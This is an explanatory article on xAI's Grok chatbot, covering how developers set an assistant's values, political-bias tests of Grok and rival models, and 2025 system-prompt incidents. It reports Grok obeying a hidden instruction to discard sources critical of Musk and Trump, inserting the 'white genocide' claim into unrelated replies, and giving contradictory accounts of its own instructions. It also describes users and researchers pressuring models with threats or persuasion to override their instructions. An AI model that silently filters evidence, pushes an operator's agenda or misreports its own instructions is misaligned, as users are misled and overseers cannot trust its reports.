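# xAI's Grok and the attempt to give an AI assistant different values

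## What xAI set out to build and where an assistant's values come from

Grok is a series of large language models (programs that write text by predicting what comes next) and the chatbot that runs on them. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, makes both. People use Grok on the social network X, in a separate app and website, and inside software that other firms build with it. Since launching Grok in November 2023, xAI has promoted it partly for its character. Musk wanted an assistant without the political leanings he saw in ChatGPT, which is made by OpenAI, a company he co-founded and whose board he left in 2018. The first versions of Grok still gave left-of-centre answers, and xAI has been adjusting it ever since.

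Grok is a useful case because Musk said publicly which answers he disliked, and xAI then tried to change them while outsiders watched and ran tests. These tests try to measure the model's default values, meaning the positions and priorities it shows when nobody has told it which to take.

### From TruthGPT to Grok

Musk first called the project TruthGPT. On 17 February 2023 he posted "What we need is TruthGPT", which gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project* quoted two months later. On 17 April Fox News aired an interview in which he told Tucker Carlson that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". Fortune (2023) described the plan as an answer to the "liberal bias" that Musk claimed to see in ChatGPT. He had already incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, but he did not announce it until July.

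SecurityWeek quoted Musk as complaining in the interview that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct". Gizmodo Australia reported that he also accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie". He seems to have meant the same thing by both phrases. Zahn (2023), in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT,'*, reported his warning that training AI to be deceptive leads to dystopia, as well as experts' doubts that he was a neutral judge of bias.

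Musk also made a safety argument, reasoning that an AI that cares about understanding the universe is unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. The last step is weak, because people harm plenty of things they find interesting. But the argument helps explain why "truth-seeking" became such a loaded word for Musk, who offered it both as protection against extinction and as a cure for political bias.

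xAI's launch post of 3 November 2023, *Announcing Grok* (2023), is much milder. xAI wrote that Grok had "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak", and asked people who hate humour not to use it. It said Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject and would have live access to posts on X, which it called a "unique and fundamental advantage". One of its stated reasons for building Grok was to make tools useful to "people of all backgrounds and political views". The post mentions ChatGPT only as a competitor on maths and coding tests and does not discuss its politics.

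### Four aims in one product

Together, the interview and the launch post contain at least four aims, and a single change to Grok can help one while hurting another. To tell the aims apart, suppose a user asks whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage.

The simplest aim is an assistant that refuses less and talks more rudely. A tester can measure success by collecting requests that other chatbots decline, counting how many Grok answers, and having readers rate the tone. This aim need not involve politics. Around the launch, an X employee demonstrated the tone with a question about when it is appropriate to listen to Christmas music, and Grok replied "whenever the hell you want". For some time xAI also offered a separate "fun mode", which it removed in December 2024. On the minimum wage, Grok would meet this aim by answering either "yes" or "no", perhaps with a joke.

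Political neutrality is much harder to define. One measure is a forced-choice test, a political questionnaire with fixed answers, on which a neutral model should score near the middle. Another is to ask the model for the best case on each side and compare the two replies for care and detail. A model could write equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage and still tick "agree" every time the questionnaire proposes one. The middle also depends on which country's opinion is the reference, since the centre of American opinion differs from the centre of French opinion. A political slant, a measured tendency to favour one side, therefore means little until the tester names the test and the reference point. Musk accepted a questionnaire score as a measure at least once, when an early test put Grok on the left and he promised to shift it "closer to politically neutral".

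Another aim is truth-seeking, which for Musk includes being willing to contradict mainstream sources. Success should mean being right, especially on questions where those sources are wrong. Counting how often Grok disagrees with newspapers doesn't measure this, because the newspapers may be correct. Truth-seeking can also answer only part of a political question. Evidence can help estimate how many jobs a given minimum wage increase would eliminate, but whether the increase is worth those losses also depends on how much one cares about the workers who keep their jobs.

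Musk often calls political correctness a form of lying, which obscures the difference between removing a political slant and improving accuracy. The two would be the same job only if every left-leaning answer were false. Some may well be, but others are judgments about how much one good matters relative to another, and correcting facts will not change them. The two aims can even conflict. Where the evidence favours one party's claim, an accurate model will look slanted on a test that puts neutral halfway between the parties.

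The fourth aim, agreement with conservatives or with Musk himself, does not appear in the launch post, but it belongs in the discussion because Musk objected to a liberal bias. Someone who sets out to counter such a bias may want an assistant with no bias or one that leans the other way to compensate, and in 2023 Musk did not say how he would tell when to stop. Grok would meet this aim if its answers came closer to those of conservative respondents or to Musk's own posts, which are different targets on any subject where he and most conservatives disagree. A finding that Grok has moved to the right therefore counts as success on this aim. It counts as success on neutrality only if Grok started on the left and stopped near the chosen middle. It has no bearing on refusals or tone, and judging accuracy would require checking the answers one by one.

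### Four places to set a value

Developers can change what an assistant says about the minimum wage at four points, which differ greatly in cost, speed and how many users a change reaches.

In pretraining, the first stage, xAI gathers a very large body of text and trains the model to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Nobody enters opinions into the weights directly. The model learns the proportions of whatever is in the text, including editorials, textbooks and forum arguments, and learns which opinions tend to come with which style of writing.

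A developer can alter values at this stage by adding, dropping or rewriting training text, and the change affects every product that uses the model. The method is imprecise, because dropping a newspaper archive that leans left on wages also removes its facts about everything else. It is also slow, and in its launch post xAI described keeping computations in step across tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, "for months on end". The models have grown since then. Grok-0, the 2023 prototype, had 33 billion parameters, or weights. Musk gave a figure of 2.5 trillion, about 75 times as many, for Grok 4.8, the version in preparation in late 2026, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026).

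After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given the question about the minimum wage, it might produce three more questions or a whole comment thread. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers that staff have written or selected. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, human raters or automatic checks score them, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. xAI calls the staff who write and rate examples AI tutors. Examples can also come from another company's model, a practice called distillation, and Musk has said that xAI did this in part with OpenAI's models.

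Values enter at this stage through the tutors' instructions and taste. Like pretraining, the stage changes the weights, so it affects every product. It takes fewer months than a new pretraining run, but it isn't quick. Musk said on 14 September 2026 that Grok 4.8 would finish its main training that week and start reinforcement learning. On 10 November it was still in reinforcement learning, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), and Musk said engineers had spent considerable time cleaning up the fine-tuning data. By 29 November, eleven weeks after the forecast, it was in beta tests with no release date, according to *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Big Hat Group. Some of the delay was unrelated to the model's answers, because xAI was also rewriting its software, which Musk said "took some extra time", as quoted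 in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. A small round of fine-tuning on an existing model would go faster.

Post-training also has side effects. Grok 4.7 came out later than Musk had forecast, probably because of a reinforcement-learning penalty on long replies, according to 凤凰网. xAI had set the penalty too high, so the model gave up early on hard tasks and checked its own work less carefully. There is no obvious reason to expect fewer side effects from a reward for, say, scepticism about the press.

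The third place is the system prompt, text that the company puts in front of every conversation to instruct the model. An employee can edit it in minutes at almost no cost, without changing the weights, and undo the edit just as fast. A change affects everyone who uses the product with that prompt, and nobody else. xAI publishes Grok system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders can follow at least some of the edits. The weakness is that the effect of a short instruction depends on what the model learned in training, and the person writing it may not foresee the result. In July 2025 xAI's instructions for Grok on X included a line about being "politically incorrect", and xAI removed the line after Grok praised Adolf Hitler there.

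The last influence is retrieval, in which the model searches the web or X and reads the text it finds before answering. xAI can change which sources the search favours, or switch the search off, without any training. But the results also change hour by hour as people post. In April 2024, when X was using Grok to summarise the news, many verified accounts spread a false story that Iran had attacked Israel, and Grok turned it into a headline and a description of the event. This could happen without any change to the model's weights or instructions. Retrieval affects only the answers to questions that trigger a search.

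In a post of 21 November 2026, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 gets release date from Elon Musk* (2026), Musk wrote that behaviour should be part of primary training. He compared supervised fine-tuning to "getting a haircut with a chainsaw" and called having a system prompt "silly". His example was Tesla's driving software, which has little to do with politics. Still, he was recommending the slowest and most expensive of the four places to set defaults, whereas xAI made many of its visible corrections to Grok in 2025 through the system prompt.

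### One question, four stages

In a hypothetical but plausible example, a pretrained model can write a union's argument for raising the minimum wage, a restaurant owner's argument against it, or an economist's survey of both. Its training text contains more writing by unions and economists than by restaurant owners, so its raw continuations favour an increase somewhat more often than not.

In post-training, the tutors prefer answers that lay out each side, mention the evidence on jobs and avoid a verdict, so the model now gives a balanced paragraph by default. Its choice of evidence may still lean a little to one side, because the tutors either missed the lean or shared it.

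xAI then adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to answer bluntly and defer less to the press. The model's answer changes from a paragraph to a verdict, but which verdict it gives depends on the weights, because the line doesn't specify one. The user may well get a blunt "yes" when xAI was hoping for a "no".

Then Grok searches X. If the most popular posts that afternoon come from furious restaurant owners, the verdict may flip, and it may flip back the next day even though neither the weights nor the prompt has changed.

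A user sees only the final answer. To find out which stage is responsible for it, a tester has to remove stages, which is partly possible because xAI offers Grok in different forms.

### The Grok bot, the app and the bare model

The Grok bot is the @grok account on X, which replies in public when users tag it under a post. It has its own instructions, and its input includes X posts. Grok Bot is a separate product, an agent the company has sold since August 2026. It has its own cloud computer and can schedule, shop and browse for paying subscribers (Teslarati, *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early*, 2026).

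The Grok app, which includes the website grok.com, answers in private. It can also search, and it has its own system prompt, which may differ from the bot's. Unprompted Grok is the model that developers reach through the programming interface, or API, which xAI opened in October 2024. It runs without xAI's consumer instructions, and developers can write their own system prompt or leave it out. If search is also off, the answers reflect the weights, so a tester sees the combined effect of pretraining and post-training and cannot separate the two. Results from the bot reflect all four stages, so the bot could test as right-leaning and unprompted Grok as left-leaning without contradiction.

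Versions matter as much as products, because each new model can bring new weights. The main ones are:

- Grok-1, November 2023. xAI published its weights in March 2024.
- Grok-1.5, May 2024.
- Grok-2, August 2024.
- Grok 3, February 2025.
- Grok 4, July 2025, released the day after the Hitler posts.
- Grok 4.1, November 2025.
- Grok 4.20 and 4.3, February and April 2026.
- Grok 4.5, July 2026, the first that the company trained with the coding-software firm Cursor, as Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported.
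- Grok 4.6, August 2026.
- Grok 4.7, 21 September 2026, still the latest public model at the end of November.

xAI took over X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI that July. In October, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", Musk said the name would become SpaceXSI, according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). "xAI" is the simplest name for the company throughout.

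## Political tests of the first Grok models, 2023 to early 2025

X opened Grok to its Premium+ subscribers on 8 December 2023. The same day, David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand who studies bias in AI, posted a chart of Grok's results on the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire. According to Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023), Grok and ChatGPT both scored as left-wing on economics and libertarian on social questions, and Grok appeared to be a little further left.

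Musk replied that the chart "exaggerates the situation" but that "we are taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". In a follow-up he said the test did not seem accurate, Business Insider reported. Rozado agreed that the chart showed Grok further left than some of his other tests had, according to a Washington Post passage reprinted in Chat AI News' *David Rozado* (2023). But he still thought it "clear" that Grok's answers to political questions were often left of centre, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023).

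Subscribers were reaching the same view from Grok's answers to their own questions. Oremus reported in *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned* (reprinted in the Press Herald) that Musk was fielding complaints from the political right two weeks after the launch. One user asked whether trans women are real women, and Grok answered "yes". An anti-vaccine influencer asked why vaccines cause autism, and Grok replied that they don't. Others were annoyed that Grok described diversity programmes, which Musk has dismissed as "propaganda", as valuable. Users got similarly progressive answers on climate change.

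Screenshots like these are weak evidence on their own. AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* points out that chatbots are so sensitive to the prompt that people can find support for whatever they want to believe. But the Post got these same responses when it ran its own tests.

The complaints also mixed a question of fact, whether vaccines cause autism, with one that depends partly on values, whether diversity programmes are worthwhile. Making Grok "politically neutral" could reasonably change only its answer to the second question.

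The Decoder reported that Musk blamed the internet, which he called "overrun with woke nonsense", and said that the beta version "will get better". Pretraining on internet text may be the cause, but that would weaken his charge that OpenAI had deliberately trained ChatGPT to lie. If internet text was enough to make Grok sound progressive against xAI's wishes, it could have done the same to ChatGPT.

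### How a forced-choice test produces a score

The Political Compass consists of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives two coordinates, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

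The table illustrates the scoring with an invented test of five economic statements. A mild answer is worth one point and a strong answer two. Left-wing answers count as negative and right-wing answers as positive, so the total can range from −10 to +10.

| Statement | First run | Question reworded | One refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum wage should rise every year | agree, −1 | agree, −1 | agree, −1 |
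| Companies run most services better than governments do | disagree, −1 | agree, +1 | disagree, −1 |
| The rich pay too much tax | strongly disagree, −2 | disagree, −1 | no answer, 0 |
| Strong unions do more harm than good | disagree, −1 | disagree, −1 | disagree, −1 |
| Cutting regulation is the best way to create jobs | agree, +1 | agree, +1 | agree, +1 |
| **Total** | **−4** | **−1** | **−2** |

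In the first run, the model scores −4, clearly on the left. In the second, the tester changes only the words before each statement, from "What is your opinion of" to "What is your view of". One answer reverses, another becomes less strong, and the model now looks nearly centrist. The third run uses the original wording, but the model declines to discuss taxes on the rich. The tester leaves that item blank, and the score halves.

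The tester could have handled the refusal differently. A random answer to the tax item would put the total anywhere from −4 to 0. Repeating the question until the model answered would produce −3 if it chose "disagree". All of these methods are defensible, but they can give the same model different political scores.

A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that strongly backs the left on two statements and the right on two others gets the same total as one that leans mildly each way. Rozado has made this point about his own tests, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the much later Grok 4.1 Fast, which had a moderate average despite holding strongly opposed positions.

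### Eleven tests, 24 models

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) provided more evidence than the single questionnaire from launch day. In December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado gave 11 questionnaires to 24 chatbots, including Grok. Each chatbot took each test ten times, for a total of 2,640 sittings. The tests included the Political Compass, the Pew Research Center's typology quiz, the American and British versions of iSideWith, which matches people to parties, and the Nolan and Eysenck tests. He chose the Nolan and Eysenck tests for their academic background and the others for their Google ranking, which does not guarantee quality.

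He asked every question in a fresh chat so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. To nudge the model to choose one of the allowed answers, he added neutral opening and closing phrases, picked at random from a prepared list, to each question. Chatbots often write a paragraph that amounts to "agree" without using the word, so he had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 read each reply and match it to an option. He checked 119 matches by hand and agreed with 93% of them.

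On average, 11% of replies contained no usable answer. For GPT-4 the figure was 33%, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. Rozado asked again up to ten times and left the item blank if he still had no usable answer. Three of the tests do not accept blanks, so he filled in random answers on those, but only 105 times in 96,240 questions.

Most of the tests put most of the models left of centre. On the Political Compass, where both axes run from −10 to +10, the average was −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, which is on the libertarian side. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of the same chatbots as centrists. Rozado could not explain this and thought it was a reason to examine more closely whether such tests are valid.

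Rozado ran Grok in its regular mode, not its "fun" one, and it landed left of centre like the other chatbots, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* pointed out. He reached the chatbots either through their APIs or by automating a web browser. xAI had no public API until October 2024, so he almost certainly tested the web version of Grok, with xAI's own instructions in place. The result therefore applies to the product subscribers were using and can't be attributed to the model's weights alone. It is also limited as evidence about Musk's promise, because Rozado was collecting answers in the weeks just after it.

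### The spinning arrow

The best-known criticism of this method appeared within weeks. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier works that used the Political Compass on language models. In ten of them, the researchers pressed the model to pick an option. To see what happens without that pressure, Röttger and colleagues tested ten models from the same period, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but not Grok.

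The researchers first showed the models the 62 propositions and the four options without telling them to choose one. Four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant failed to give one about a quarter of the time. In 95 of the 100 invalid replies the researchers read, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides. Six were outright refusals. A forced-choice test therefore discards mostly balanced replies, which is a problem if it is meant to measure whether an assistant is neutral.

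Next they increased the pressure in steps, first telling the models to "Only answer with the label", then warning that the tester would otherwise lose their job, and finally that the tester's grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied. The GPT-4 models hardly ever did, and Meta's Llama 2 models stopped complying once the threats began.

Wording mattered even more than the invented example suggests. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the question in front of each proposition, all with the same meaning. GPT-3.5's coordinates were −1.5 and −1.9 when they asked how it "perceives" the propositions, and −3.2 and −4.4 when they asked it to "state" its opinion. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart before the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 propositions under one wording and disagreed with them under another.

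The final test replaced the answer options with a request for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on none. Most of the changes on economic questions were from left to right. Relying on the questionnaire alone would have overstated how left-wing GPT-3.5 was when it wrote freely.

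Röttger and colleagues concluded that the results of such tests may be closer to arbitrary than reliable when applied to language models. They advised researchers to test models the way people use them, vary the wording, and limit their claims to the setting they tested.

Rozado rejected the spinning-arrow metaphor because the models' scores were consistent. They typically varied by only about 8% between runs of the same test, even though he changed the wording around the questions each time, and they leaned the same way across different tests and companies' models. When he answered the questionnaires at random, the scores were near the centre.

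I think the two results fit together better than the argument suggests.

Rozado drew a new wrapping phrase for every question, so the effects of wording probably cancelled out within each sitting. Röttger and colleagues used one phrasing for all 62 propositions in each sitting, so any bias it introduced would have accumulated. The direction of the lean was the same under both methods. GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model, the two that Röttger and colleagues tested with all ten wordings, landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart every time.

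A model's exact distance from the centre does not hold up when the phrasing changes, and neither do small gaps between models. Grok's position slightly to the left of ChatGPT in the launch-day story could easily have come from the phrasing, so it is not a sound basis for any conclusion.

### What American readers saw

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and his Stanford co-authors Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did not give the models fixed answers to choose from. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, including xAI, and had Americans judge the replies, as Harrison (2025) described in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*.

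One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because the penalty gives people no second chance. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw a left-wing slant. A Google model that had been told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

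The raters were 10,007 Americans who made 180,126 judgments, or 18 each, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They compared anonymised answers head to head, so Musk's reputation could not affect how they judged Grok's. According to Grimmer in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, raters said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then in which direction.

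The researchers averaged these judgments into a score for each model, with negative numbers indicating a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and readers saw a Democratic slant on 27 of the 30 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, with no perceived slant on 21 topics. If each judgment counts as −1, 0 or +1, as seems likely, o3's score shows a modest but noticeable lean, with verdicts of Democratic slant outnumbering Republican ones by 17 for every 100 judgments.

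OpenAI's models were perceived as the most left-leaning of any company's, with a slant about four times that of Google's. xAI's came second. Republicans and Democrats both put them there, and their agreement is telling because Democrats had less reason to object to left-leaning answers. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that when Hall and his co-authors repeated the exercise on models released by late summer 2025, Grok came first.

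This method avoids the main problem with the questionnaires, because the models wrote freely instead of choosing from fixed answers. But its reference point is American opinion in 2025. Hall also accepts that people may find a factually wrong answer neutral or a correct one biased. The researchers mostly chose topics that depend on values, which reduces this problem, though tariffs and gun control also involve many disputed facts.

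They also found that instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted. The models used more words like "complex" and "balance", and readers trusted them more. xAI could have put such an instruction in Grok's system prompt, but careful, two-sided answers would not have suited the rebellious assistant it had advertised.

### Grok 3 and the question of cause

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado gave three of his tests to newer models and again found the conversational ones left of centre on average. In a separate update on four tests, he reported that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was closer to the centre than its rivals. Yet at about the same time, the Stanford raters placed xAI's models second furthest left. The Stanford ranking combines each company's models, so it may not describe Grok 3. Grok 3 may also have been more moderate when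 answering questionnaires than when writing paragraphs. Of the two results, only the questionnaire one looks like progress on Musk's promise.

The evidence suggests that, up to early 2025, Grok's political answers were a little left of the American center and much like those of the competitors it was supposed to differ from. Musk's stated intention to build something different was evidently not enough to produce it.

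These tests don't show why Grok came out this way. Rozado also gave his questionnaires to five models that had only been through pretraining. They scored near the centre, which might suggest that the lean enters in post-training, but they often answered incoherently, and their scores were mostly indistinguishable from random answers. He considered three possible explanations for the lean. Staff who write and rate training examples might unintentionally pass on the norms of their culture. Companies might have trained their models on ChatGPT's output and picked up its politics, though he doubted that this could explain the lean in all 24 models. Or the lean might have been in the pretraining text all along and become measurable only once post-training had taught the models to answer questions. Musk's complaint about the internet is a version of this last explanation, which Rozado's data could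 neither support nor rule out.

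## Instructions and answers about Musk, Trump and South Africa in 2025

The political tests measured how Grok answered on ordinary days. On several days in 2025 its answers changed abruptly, and in two cases xAI confirmed that someone had edited the system prompt. Such edits show how much an instruction can change a model's answers when its training stays the same. The evidence is messier than a test's, though, because outsiders worked mostly from screenshots and xAI decided how much to disclose.

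### February: a line about sources

Within days of Grok 3's release in February 2025, its answers embarrassed its owner, Elon Musk, who was then advising President Trump on cutting the federal government. When users asked who in America deserved the death penalty, Grok named Trump. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) describes an answer that put him first, and The Insider's *Truth doesn't bend for billionaires* describes one that put him second, after the dead financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Another user asked for the five biggest spreaders of disinformation on X, and Grok's list began with Musk and Trump.

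Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who led its engineering, called the death-penalty answer a "really terrible and bad failure". xAI added a line to the prompt to stop Grok from commenting on who deserves to die, and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause. According to The Insider, users who reworded the question still got answers. The line covered one kind of question and did not change whatever in the weights was producing Trump's name.

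By 23 February users had found another new instruction. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credited the find to an X user known as Wyatt Walls, whose screenshots showed the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok could follow it without defending either man, by searching as usual and discarding the pages most relevant to the question. A user would then get an answer that looked researched but left out the main evidence.

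Grok could reveal the instruction even while obeying it. In a transcript that The Insider reprinted, Grok told Walls that "without leaning on those off-limits sources" it could not name a single biggest spreader.

Walls then urged Grok not to let xAI silence it and encouraged it to swear. Grok's next replies insulted Musk and Trump and called the instruction "a blatant gag order". The Insider presented this as Grok fighting back, but Walls had supplied the grievance, the tone and most of the argument, and chatbots often go along with an insistent user. The exchange shows that a user could talk the model out of following the instruction, though it's poor evidence that the model would have objected by itself.

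The line cannot have lasted more than a few days, because Grok 3 was only about a week old. Babuschkin said xAI reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. He blamed a recruit from OpenAI who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He said Musk was not involved at any point. According to The Decoder, he also said that reviewers had missed the change before a larger update went live. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review.

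The line's existence is well established because screenshots showed it and Babuschkin confirmed it. His statements are the only evidence of who wrote it, why, and whether Musk knew.

Removing the line brought the old answers back only temporarily. TheWrap's *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader* reported that on Sunday 23 February, Grok answered "Elon Musk" when asked who was the biggest disinformation spreader on X. On Monday, it answered the same question with six paragraphs that ended without naming anyone. In April, The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 still hedged, even after rephrased and follow-up questions. Grok now also questioned the definition of misinformation, much as Musk does.

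xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed in the meantime, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), which suspected quieter methods such as further fine-tuning. That is possible. But Grok 2 and Grok 3 have different weights, so a cause that the two versions share is at least as likely, and one candidate is search. By that Monday the web was filling up with articles about Grok, Musk and misinformation, and a model that read them might well treat the question as controversial. The hedged answer is also easier to defend than the blunt one, because "biggest" depends on whether one counts posts, views or harm. When The Decoder reported a call for xAI to be open about its other controls as well as its prompts, Babuschkin's reply was "Good point".

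### May: "white genocide" in answers about baseball

The claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide, particularly on farms, is a far-right conspiracy theory. Police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is the usual motive (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had been promoting the claim for months when the United States admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees on 12 May 2025. Grok had been rejecting the claim when users asked about it, contradicting its owner.

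On Wednesday 14 May the Grok bot on X began raising the claim unprompted. When a baseball podcast asked for the statistics of the Baltimore shortstop Gunnar Henderson, Grok gave them and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). A user asked how often HBO had changed its name and got the correct answer, followed by a paragraph on South Africa. Another asked for a message from Pope Leo XIV in the language of the video game Fortnite, and the reply moved from squadmates and building a base to the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". When users complained that this was off-topic, Grok apologised and then often returned to the subject.

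CNBC reproduced the behaviour from several X accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025), and Gizmodo confirmed it separately. It stopped within hours, and many of the replies were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it announced that at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. xAI said the person had circumvented its code review. It did not name the person or give the wording of the instruction.

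An edit to the prompt is a plausible explanation. According to Platformer, two computer scientists told 404 Media that editing the prompt is how you would change a chatbot's output very quickly and without regard for side effects. But the public has only xAI's account of what happened inside the company, including its claim that nobody authorised the change.

### Four explanations from Grok

The only evidence for what the instruction said comes from Grok, which kept changing its explanation:

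- On Wednesday it told CNBC that it appeared someone had instructed it to address the topic, and that Musk was the likely influence.
- By Thursday morning it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas.
- On Thursday it also told Fortune that its "creators at xAI" had directed it to accept the genocide narrative as real and to treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. This, it wrote, "conflicted with my core design".
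- In a further reply, which The Present Age (2025) reproduced, it denied any directive and blamed a technical glitch caused by "an over-weighted subset of training data".

These can't all be true, and Grok had no reliable way to check which was. A model has access to its current system prompt, but not to one the company has since removed. It can, however, search for what people are writing about it. On Wednesday Grok's replies to CNBC cited X posts and press reports about its behaviour, so some of its apparent confession probably came from users' guesses.

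The explanation Grok gave Fortune is the most credible of the four. It is specific, matches the song that kept turning up in the off-topic replies, and fits xAI's later statement. Grok also gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci a purported text of the instruction, but xAI did not confirm it, and Platformer rightly warned that chatbots make things up.

### How one instruction reached every answer

If Grok's account to Fortune is roughly right, it explains why South Africa came up in unrelated answers. The system prompt precedes every question the bot answers. A well-trained model will usually ignore a line such as "if the user asks about South Africa, mention the farm attacks" when the question is about baseball. But an order to accept a position and reflect it in its answers has no such condition, so a model that follows it faithfully has to mention South Africa even under a post about a shortstop.

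This also explains why users' complaints had so little effect. Each new reply started from the same prompt, which still contained the instruction, and the user's objection was only more text beside it.

Platformer compared the episode with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. Anthropic found the patterns of activity inside its model Claude that represent the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. Claude then recommended spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. Anthropic's method was far more complicated than adding a sentence to a prompt, but the result was similar because the amplification also affected every conversation, whether or not the bridge was relevant.

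If xAI's prompt really told Grok to accept the genocide claim as real, Grok only partly complied, moving from rejecting the claim to treating it as an open question. In its reply about HBO, Grok wrote that courts and experts attributed the killings to general crime, and ended by saying it was "skeptical of both narratives". In its reply about Fortnite, it mentioned that courts had dismissed the genocide claim as a myth, then called the truth "murky". The instruction almost completely determined the topic, but the opinion was a compromise between the instruction and whatever Grok had learned in training or found by searching. Platformer concluded from both cases that models ultimately express what their creators tell them to, which is too strong for Grok.

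The edit made Grok raise the subject everywhere, even in replies to baseball fans, but it only partly changed what Grok said about the subject, and that was the politically important part. A more careful author could have limited the instruction to relevant questions, and people might not have noticed. *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, an essay from *The Conversation* reprinted by Talking Points Memo, warned that people can deliberately abuse techniques developed to make AI safer. That risk exists regardless of who edited the prompt in May. The timing and Musk's known views make it natural to suspect him, but they would also fit an employee trying to please him, and no evidence has settled the matter.

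### The Holocaust answer and the published prompts

On Thursday 15 May, the day after the South Africa replies, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. According to The Independent (2025), Grok cited historical records for a figure of around six million, then said it was "sceptical of these figures" because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide. Grok later attributed the answer to a "programming error" on 14 May that had made it question mainstream narratives.

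That explanation has the same weakness as Grok's other accounts of itself. On 19 May The Decoder noted that xAI had not said whether the answer was connected to the unauthorised change. The answer may have been a side effect of an instruction to doubt official accounts of South Africa, as The Decoder suggested two days later.

The prompts that xAI published on GitHub that month point to another possibility. The instructions for the bot included "You are extremely skeptical" and "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", as quoted in Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. For the "Explain this Post" button on X, xAI asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is slang for holding opinions without caring who disapproves, and is popular on the right.)

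These official instructions prescribe an attitude without specifying which questions it applies to, a flaw the South Africa instruction appears to have shared. An instruction to be extremely sceptical applies equally to a press release and to one of the best-documented crimes in history. The Holocaust answer, which states the established figure and then adds scepticism, looks like what a model might write if it took that instruction literally, though this is only a guess based on one answer. By 21 May The Decoder was getting mainstream academic answers about both the Holocaust and South Africa, which counts somewhat against the guess if the sceptical lines were still in place.

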